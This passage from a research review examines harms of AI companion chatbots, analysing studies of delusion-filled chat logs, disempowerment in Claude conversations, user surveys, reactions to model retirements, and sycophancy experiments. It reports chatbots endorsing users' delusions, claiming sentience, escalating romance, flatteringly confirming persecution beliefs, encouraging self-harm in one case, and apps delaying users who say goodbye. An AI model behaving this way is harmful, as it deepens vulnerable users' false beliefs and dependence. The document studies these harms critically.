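| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 of 19 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 19 of 19 |
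| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 18 of 19 |

Elsewhere, Moore and colleagues write that all 19 logs contained romantic messages from users, perhaps because they counted people who sent fewer than five. Chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages, more than a fifth of their messages, but the average share per participant was only 9.1%, so a few of the heaviest users account for much of the total.

To check Gemini's coding, the researchers had three people rate each of 560 messages. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, which is moderate to fairly good. Gemini assigned codes too often, and the human majority confirmed only 183 of its 299. Of the messages Gemini flagged, people confirmed 13 of 14 in which the chatbot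 claimed sentience and 11 of 12 in which it was romantic, but only 4 of 13 in which it gave the user's ideas grand significance. The figures on sentience and romance are therefore among the more trustworthy, although the check covered only 20 messages for each code.

#### Keeping the same partner

Some participants worked hard to keep the same chatbot character across conversations. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted it into several conversations and revised it over time. Another invented a greeting to test whether the chatbot was still the same one. Persistence can come from a user's own efforts as well as from a product's memory. To Moore and colleagues, the fear that a company might erase a companion believed to be conscious also seemed to contribute to delusions about AI developers.

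After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did so within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual. The odds that it claimed or implied sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual. Part of the sentience result comes from the definitions, because a chatbot message containing "I love you" could count both as romantic and as a claim to have feelings.

#### What accompanied longer conversations

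Moore and colleagues also counted how many messages followed each message in a conversation. They then compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative position, such as halfway through. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot message that claimed sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

The finding does not show that romance or claims of sentience kept people talking. If romance is more common in long conversations, more messages will tend to follow romantic ones even if romance does not prolong the conversation. For example, a message halfway through a 40-message conversation has 20 messages after it, while one halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200. The analysis also did not adjust for differences between participants, so a person who wrote both romantically and at length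 would strengthen the result.

The logs do show how chatbots responded when users were in danger. Two researchers manually confirmed that users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases. Gemini flagged replies as encouraging or facilitating self-harm in 9.9% of cases, but human raters had confirmed only 3 of 10 such flags in the earlier check, so the true rate is uncertain. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

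### Four pathways of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated whether users led the chatbots into delusion or the chatbots led the users. Message counts cannot show this, so they used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs. They analysed 390,447 messages, each labelled for whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes and fiction.

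There are four pathways by which one message could influence a later one. A user may influence the chatbot, and the chatbot may influence the user. Each may also influence itself. A person who has announced a discovery may repeat it, and a chatbot's earlier replies remain in its input and affect what it writes next. Mehta and colleagues gave each pathway a strength, β (beta), and a decay rate, λ (lambda), and predicted each message as follows:

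log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁ Σ e^(−λ₁k) + β₂ Σ e^(−λ₂k)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the message endorses a delusion, and α (alpha) is the speaker's starting level. The first sum covers the other speaker's earlier delusional messages in the conversation, and the second covers the speaker's own. For each of these messages, k is the number of turns the speaker has had since, including the one the model is predicting. A message's influence shrinks with every turn, and the influences of several delusional messages in quick succession add up.

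| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths overstate the difference between user and chatbot, because influence starts to fade before the first reply and the user's fades faster. One delusional message from the user adds 5.68 × e^(−1.51) = 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion. With no other influences, this raises a typical chatbot's chance of doing so from about 7% to 21%. One delusional chatbot message adds 1.25 × e^(−0.86) = 0.53 to the log-odds that the user's next message is delusional, which raises the chance from about 5% to 8%.

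On the second turn, the user's message adds 0.28 and the chatbot's adds 0.22. By the third, the figures are 0.06 and 0.09, so the chatbot's message has more influence. The two are equal after about 2.3 turns, the value of n at which 5.68 × e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86n). Mehta and colleagues describe the user's influence as short-lived and the chatbot's as longer-lasting. That is correct, but both influences halve in less than one turn, and both are weak by the time they are equal.

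Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from a user influences the chatbot more (1.6) than one from the chatbot influences the user (0.9). The averages in the table are higher for the chatbot's influence on the user, though, probably because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages (59,822 against 27,677). The margins of error for the two averages overlap, so their order is uncertain.

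The chatbot's influence on itself is clearly the largest on average. A single delusional reply adds 0.95 to the log-odds that the next reply is delusional, 0.73 for the one after that and 0.56 for the third. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the accumulated effect raised the odds of a delusion more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one. In the persona-drift experiments, by contrast, the latest user message mattered most, perhaps partly because those conversations were short and simulated.

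The analysis resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it cannot measure what a memory profile or text the user pasted in carried over from earlier conversations.

#### Testing whether influence runs both ways

To test for a loop, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user, so that the chatbot only echoed the user's delusions. The full model fitted the data far better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, where three unnecessary extra parameters would typically produce about 3). This result, from real users, agrees with the earlier simulations of paranoid conversations.

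With about 181,000 user messages, even a weak relationship would produce a large test statistic. The test is therefore strong evidence that chatbot messages help to predict what users write next, but it does not measure how strong the relationship is.

Prediction of this kind is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events Granger-causes another if knowing the past of both predicts the second better than knowing the second's past alone. Causes come before their effects, so a real influence should normally leave such a pattern. But the pattern can also appear without any influence, as when a barometer falls before a storm.

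Imperfect labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose a man already believes that strangers are sending him signals, and he writes that the number 11 has been following him around. The remark is vague, and the software fails to label it as delusional. The chatbot replies that the number is a message meant for him, and the software labels this reply correctly. He then states his belief outright. In the model, the chatbot's reply predicts the change in the man's messages, even though his belief was the same throughout.

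The software often mislabelled messages. Human raters confirmed 67% of the user messages it had labelled delusional, and it found 80% of those the raters had identified. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error. They add that a label describes what someone wrote, which may not reflect how firmly they believe it.

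### Whether chatbots cause delusions or accompany them

The rival view is that users already had their delusions, and that the episodes would have unfolded in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. This view has some historical support. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later featured in delusions without necessarily causing them. Even endorsing a delusion may do no more harm than contradicting it, because people with delusions often don't change their minds when contradicted.

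Several of the logs do not easily fit the simplest version of this view. One user began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character that the chatbot played. Another asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third came to believe they had found a way to see into the future, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. In these cases, the chatbot supplied part of the belief through its replies to the user, which a television could not have done. But a person who is already becoming ill may also begin by writing a screenplay, and might have developed a different delusion without a chatbot.

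The dispute is easier to handle if the start of a delusion is separated from its growth. Odd beliefs are fairly common among healthy people, and a clinical delusion differs mainly in how much it preoccupies and distresses a person and how firmly they hold it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn a harmless belief into a serious one by prolonging discussion of it, especially in people who are already vulnerable. On this account, a chatbot could be partly responsible for the outcome even if the user introduced the idea.

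The logs are consistent with that account but cannot confirm it. All 19 people had suffered serious episodes, and the researchers had no comparison group of people who raised similar ideas with a chatbot and then lost interest. A model fitted to such logs may describe conversations that end badly but not most conversations about strange ideas. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke delusions in an experiment. A trial that randomly varied when users received a safer version of a chatbot would be easier to defend, and would test whether the chatbot's behaviour makes a difference.

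### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Logs from ordinary use give a better idea of how rare such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their software, Clio, uses language models to classify and summarise conversations so that researchers need not read them. One Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the rest.

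The study concerns "situational disempowerment", which occurs when someone's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes.

| Type of potential | What happens in the conversation | Example of a severe case |
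|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion or fabricates information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values | The user does this across many areas of life |

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe type, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe types each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

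Rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, as did about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness. The rate for software development, which made up around 40% of all use, was below 1%. As in OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT, the overall average doesn't show where the risk is concentrated.

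The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgments. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chat to report that its advice went wrong. But with rates this low, even a few false positives could inflate them substantially. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in every 5,000 harmless conversations would add 0.02 percentage points, more than the whole rate for actions. Claude's ratings fell within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels.

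#### Attachment and the route to false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues also rated users' attachment to the AI. Pleasant routines counted as mild, while a severe case could include the statement "I don't know who I am without you". Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment became more common as attachment increased. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority were more strongly associated with actual disempowerment than vulnerability and reliance were. This is some of the most direct evidence from ordinary use that perceived relationships and influence are correlated, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The same model also rated attachment and disempowerment from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have scored highly on both.

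Claude risked distorting users' views of reality mainly through sycophantic validation, which was more common than invented facts. This fits the controlled tests of sycophancy. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users typically sought such validation and built on it, and most groups of conversations escalated. A similar pattern appears in the logs of people who reported harm, although those logs mostly came from a different company's chatbot.

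The two sets of logs cannot provide a single rate of harm because Moore and colleagues counted messages from people selected because something had gone wrong, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations from users in general. The share of conversations also cannot be converted into a share of people. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is 1,140, which might come from 1,140 people or from 100 people with about 11 each. Sharma and colleagues also judged each conversation separately, so they would miss a belief or an attachment that grew slowly over several weeks.

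#### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using conversations on which users had chosen to submit feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the kind of people who submit feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any model.

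In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three types received a higher than usual proportion of thumbs-up ratings. People who submit feedback are not a random sample, but a developer that trained on such ratings would be learning from their opinions. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

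Some users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged. Some of them later said "it wasn't me", but users can click thumbs-up as soon as a draft appears, which may explain part of the approval.

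## Surveys of users and reactions when a system changes

Researchers have to ask users whether they are content with their lives or have friends to call, because chat logs don't record this. They can also study how users react when a company changes the AI. These changes happen for reasons unrelated to any one user, so studying them can reveal more about cause and effect than a single survey can.

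### What Character.AI users report

Character.AI is a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as fictional heroes, romantic partners or therapists. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 of its adult users in the United States for *The Rise of AI Companions*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026. All had used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. A group of 237 also donated their chat histories.

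Estimates of how many people use the service for companionship depend on how researchers ask. When participants had to choose one main reason, 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with a chatbot. People can open an app for fun and still come to regard a character as a friend. They may also be describing a fictional relationship, since 68.0% of the donated sessions included romantic or intimate role-play, and people who write a love scene with a character don't necessarily think of that character as their partner.

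The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. Typical scores were between 4 and 5. Participants who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower than other participants who used chatbots as intensively (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70).

Among people whose main reason for use was not companionship, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with well-being 0.30 points higher. Among companionship users, this association was 0.31 points smaller, or about zero, so intensive users had about the same well-being as light ones. Companionship users' well-being was, however, 0.30 points lower for each additional standard deviation of willingness to share personal matters. Both patterns depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason, and neither was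 significant when the researchers identified companionship from participants' own descriptions.

Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and their well-being was much lower. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intensive use among people with small networks was also associated with poor well-being. The paper's own regression does not support that description. Among people with small networks, heavier users had higher well-being than lighter users. For someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with well-being 0.36 points higher, compared with 0.14 points for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger than average. The study better supports a more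 modest conclusion, that chatbot companionship did not make up for having few close ties. Having a small network was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent whether or not people used chatbots for companionship.

### Which came first

Time with a chatbot may replace time with people and so make users less happy. Unhappy people may also seek out chatbots. Or a third factor, such as a move to a new city, may make people both unhappy and keen to chat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Their survey also left out anyone who had tried the service and given it up, whether because it did not help or because they no longer needed it.

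In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more tended to spend less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier.

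These associations were small. Once the researchers accounted for later use, intensity at the first survey did not significantly predict well-being a year later. The indirect association through continued use was significant, but one additional standard deviation of initial intensity predicted well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower.

The follow-up still does not establish the direction of cause, because its most important measurements were taken at the same time. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. Their main models also did not test the reverse possibility, that low well-being leads to heavier chatbot use later. The earlier year-long observational study supports that possibility, since less connected people in it later used social chatbots more.

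Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the online panel from which the team recruited them. Those who returned had started out less happy and used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but the correction relies on the factors they measured and on assumptions about unmeasured factors.

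### Benefits that users report

Many users believe chatbots help them. Character.AI users in the first survey described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, though some also said they used it too much and withdrew from other people. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites a survey of almost 3,000 people in which 42% found AI companions easier to talk to and 43% considered them better listeners.

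*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom (3%) wrote that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody had asked them directly, so the true number may be higher. But a survey of current users misses people who deleted the app because it failed or harmed them. Scientific American describes research in which many Replika users praised the app's support, but it told one user who asked about cutting themselves with a razor that they should.

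These reports are consistent with the finding that companionship users have lower well-being. Hospital patients are in worse health than other people even when their treatment works, and lonely users may likewise be less happy than other people but happier than they would be without a chatbot. They may also mistake short-term comfort for lasting improvement, as the month-long trials suggest some people do. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of social media posts and users' own accounts that points to the same risk, although the researchers stress that effects vary greatly with context.

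### Two updates as natural experiments

A chatbot update can create a natural experiment, in which an event that researchers did not arrange changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to those people. If users become distressed just after the update, their distress cannot have caused it. Surveys alone often cannot rule out this kind of reverse causation.

In a 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied one update to Replika and one to ChatGPT. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic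 than GPT-4o, which many people liked.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | None | Advance publicity |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The rise was 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. People who choose an app built for intimacy may react more strongly when it changes. But the two updates also differed in how much warning users had and in what they lost, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

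Neither forum had a comparison group whose chatbot stayed the same, and the people posting may have changed along with the mood. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in the month before an update, 130 of them negative. The next month, its regular members write as before, but angry newcomers add 400 negative posts. Now 530 of 1,400 posts are negative, so the negative share has risen from 13% to 38%, although no regular member feels worse. The newcomers' distress might be real, but the percentages would be a poor measure of how many users felt it.

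Reddit posts also leave out people who were not bothered by the change. De Freitas acknowledges that forum members are more likely to be heavy users and that the team measured language, not clinical conditions. He expects, but has not shown, that average users react in the same direction but less strongly. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review of research on such changes, concludes that disruption, users' earlier vulnerabilities and distress are associated, but that the evidence does not establish causes.

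Angry posts might come from customers who had lost a feature they paid for. To distinguish disappointment from grief, De Freitas and his colleagues asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. Users did not expect losing their companion to disappoint them noticeably more than losing a favourite app, brand or car, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology. A pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. This supports the view that some users would feel a different kind of loss, although people often predict their own feelings badly.

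### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) finds that forum posts about emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for mental health support or becoming attached to a model, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release and long before OpenAI replaced it. The timing is consistent with the idea that the model's manner encouraged such use, but the rapid growth in ChatGPT's users during those years may also have contributed.

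When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Ingram, in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*, quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked publicly on how attached some people were to particular models. Thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model as a legacy option.

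The return was temporary, and OpenAI set a final shutdown for 13 February 2026. The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) reported the next day on users who were angry and grieving. Many gathered on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with 48,000 members for people with AI partners. They complained that the newer GPT-5.1 and 5.2 lacked the emotion and understanding of the model they preferred.

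Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, according to The Decoder. About 27% showed attachment to the model, but the main driver of the protest was being forced to switch. For example, a novelist who has spent months learning how to get good drafts from one model has reason to object to its removal even if she feels no attachment to it.

The retirement may also have had a benefit. GPT-4o was the model changed by the flattering update of April 2025, and it wrote most of the chatbot messages whose model could be identified in the logs of people with delusions. Its warmth, which some users mourned, may have helped mislead others. The grief of those who missed it was a real harm, but it does not show that keeping the model would have been better for users overall.

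The sequence of withdrawal, return and retirement could provide stronger evidence than a single update. If the same users became distressed when the model was withdrawn, recovered when it returned and became distressed again when it was retired, an unrelated event would be unlikely to explain the pattern. Researchers would need to follow individual users to test this, because changes in who posts on a forum could produce the same pattern.

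### What users could not replace

De Freitas found that users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else", although the service continued. Kirk and colleagues argue that an assistant seems irreplaceable because of the information it builds up about its user. But ChatGPT's memories belong to the account, not the model, so they should have survived the switch to GPT-5. Users who still felt a loss apparently missed the old model's way of speaking more than the information stored about them.

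*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) records similar, earlier complaints from Replika users of "post-update blues", when a companion spoke differently, lost memories or seemed emotionally unavailable. Some users restored the old personality by rating replies up or down, but the next major update reset it. Memory and manner changed together here, so the complaints cannot show which loss hurt users more.

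Lange's view of a companion as a role that different models can fill matches how companies run these products, but the protesters did not accept the new model in the role. They wanted GPT-4o back, which OpenAI had always run as many identical copies. They insisted on the same character but would accept another copy of it, whereas few people would accept a copy of a dead friend.

Users also try to prevent or reverse such losses. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examines how members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and similar communities create, maintain and recover their companions. But some losses are permanent. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users reported grief comparable to that of losing a person, and that companies gave them no closure.

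### Whether this is attachment

Grief at a loss is not enough to show attachment in the psychological sense. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers, and Mary Ainsworth and others extended it to bonds later in life. The theory has four main conditions for attachment: a person wants to stay close to the other, is distressed by separation, turns to them for comfort when upset (a safe haven), and gains enough security from them to explore and act independently (a secure base).

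De Freitas, who wrote *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion users meet all four conditions.

| Condition | Evidence he cites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close | Fourteen interviewed Replika users talked to it daily; in another study, users felt closer to it than to anyone but a family member | Daily use can be a habit, and people who felt no closeness had less reason to keep using it |
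| Separation distress | Reactions to the Replika and GPT-5 updates | Self-selected posts |
| Safe haven | Conversations relieve loneliness for a time | A stranger relieved it about as well |
| Secure base | Students given a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt more connected to their university | A wellness program may work differently from a companion |

He accepts that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. This condition matters most for users' welfare because it distinguishes a bond that helps someone go out and make friends from one that keeps them at home. The British trial did not test for a secure base, but it adds stronger evidence on separation distress, because random assignment to a warm model increased it.

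De Freitas also calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other objects of attachment have only in part. Celebrities don't reply, pets can't hold a conversation, and friends are sometimes unavailable or critical. The term works better for comparing AI companions with other technologies than with people or pets. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their chatbot, and ordinary ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship for closeness.

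Other researchers object to using the word "attachment" for AI at all, or want a stricter standard. *Human-AI attachment* describes scholars who require all the classic conditions for attachment, so warm feelings or frequent use would not be enough. On that view, a user who grieves for GPT-4o but never drew confidence from it had an emotional bond but not an attachment.

Another group of studies treats the same behaviour as addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, covers eight studies of emotional dependence and finds that five used addiction frameworks even though they examined attachment-related behaviour. If a questionnaire counts missing a chatbot as a symptom, someone with a strong but harmless bond can score as addicted. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction also say there is little evidence of serious consequences or impaired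 daily life. How often someone uses a chatbot doesn't show whether they are addicted. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use one equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other to manage distress.

### Questions that would tell them apart

Existing scales measure some aspects of attachment to AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It measures emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. Its three themes do not include a secure base, and a person can replace human contact with AI without being attached to any particular system.

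To distinguish attachment from addiction, a questionnaire would need items on each condition, loss of control and harm. The following items are invented examples.

| What the item tests | Statement to agree or disagree with |
|---|---|
| Staying close | I like to have this AI within reach even when I have nothing to ask it |
| Separation distress | I would miss this AI even if an equally capable one took over with the same memories |
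| Safe haven | When I am upset I turn to this AI, and I feel calmer afterwards |
| Secure base | Knowing I can talk to it makes me readier to try difficult things without it |
| Wanting without liking | I keep talking to it although I no longer enjoy it |
| Loss of control | I have tried to cut down and failed |
| Harm | Because of it, I have lost sleep, neglected work or seen less of my friends |

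A user who agrees with the first four statements and rejects the last three has a bond that meets the classic conditions for attachment and shows no sign of addiction. If the answers are reversed, the user has trouble controlling their use, and attachment does not explain it. Researchers would need to check answers to the secure-base statement against behaviour, for example with a diary of social activities, because people may credit a chatbot with confidence they already had.

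When a model's retirement is announced in advance, researchers could test whether these answers predict users' reactions by surveying users before the shutdown and again a month after it. Users attached to the retired model should still miss it even if they have a good substitute, while those who depend on chatbots in general should soon use another one just as heavily.

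## Design choices that strengthen or weaken attachment and influence

An AI company can change how its assistant gives advice, offers comfort or says goodbye without changing what the assistant can do. Researchers have run careful experiments on several design choices that may harm users, including constant agreement and emotional farewells. They have done much less testing of features meant to protect users, such as reminders to take a break, although the law now requires some of these features.

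### Agreement in personal advice

Most tests of sycophancy examine only the model. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also examined how sycophancy affects users. They studied social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions or self-image. This can involve disagreeing with the user, as when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her.

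The researchers first compared 11 models with people. Their main finding was that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, which appears to mean percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%. That rate excludes replies that took no explicit position. The median model gave a clear endorsement or rejection for only 885 of 3,027 requests, so the 87% rate overstates how uniformly the models flattered users.

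Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

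| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The advice is of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

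The comparison overstates how much an ordinary developer could achieve by reducing sycophancy. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the critical chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. There was no comparison group with an even-handed chatbot or with no chatbot. The 1.03-point gap could therefore come from flattery raising people's confidence, criticism lowering it, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to create because readers often took neutral replies as agreement.

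For the live chat, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right and received bad advice from the critical chatbot. The two experiments with imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had agreed on who was at fault, but participants had no real friendship to lose. In all three experiments, researchers measured intentions within minutes of the advice and did not check whether participants later apologised.

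The commercial disadvantage of disagreeing is clearer. In the live chat, people who used the sycophantic model rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher than people who used the critical model rated theirs, and they trusted their model more. Many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. A company that made its assistant more willing to disagree could expect some users to like it less, at least at first.

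### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether further training to make a model friendlier also changes the substance of its answers, which developers tend to assume it doesn't. They studied five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They rewrote the AI's side of real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained each model on the result. The training set contained 1,617 conversations, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

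The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In one example, a user says she feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and tells her she is right.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
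|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. The paper's abstract cites increases of 10 to 30 points. Those presumably describe the worst conditions, because the averages for the four sets of questions ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points. But the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so an average increase of 7.4 points is large for a model that was mostly right.

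Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations, the models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher.

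A friendly tone seems to distort judgement mainly through the agreement that tends to come with it. That would explain why tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment. They varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, but kept the verdict the same in both styles. Ibrahim and colleagues did not fix the models' answers, and the warm models agreed more often. The explanation would also fit the rise in sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues measured when they steered a model towards warmth.

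It may be possible to train a model that is both kind and firm. Ibrahim and colleagues claim only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent by default, and they did not try to train for both at once. Their tests used single questions rather than long conversations, and involved no users. Making an assistant cold would remove some of its appeal, although the British trial suggests that much of that appeal fades within a month. Attachment in that trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so avoiding only extreme warmth would not be enough to limit it.

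### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Users often say goodbye before they leave a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones. An app can therefore detect when a user is about to leave and respond in a way that delays them.

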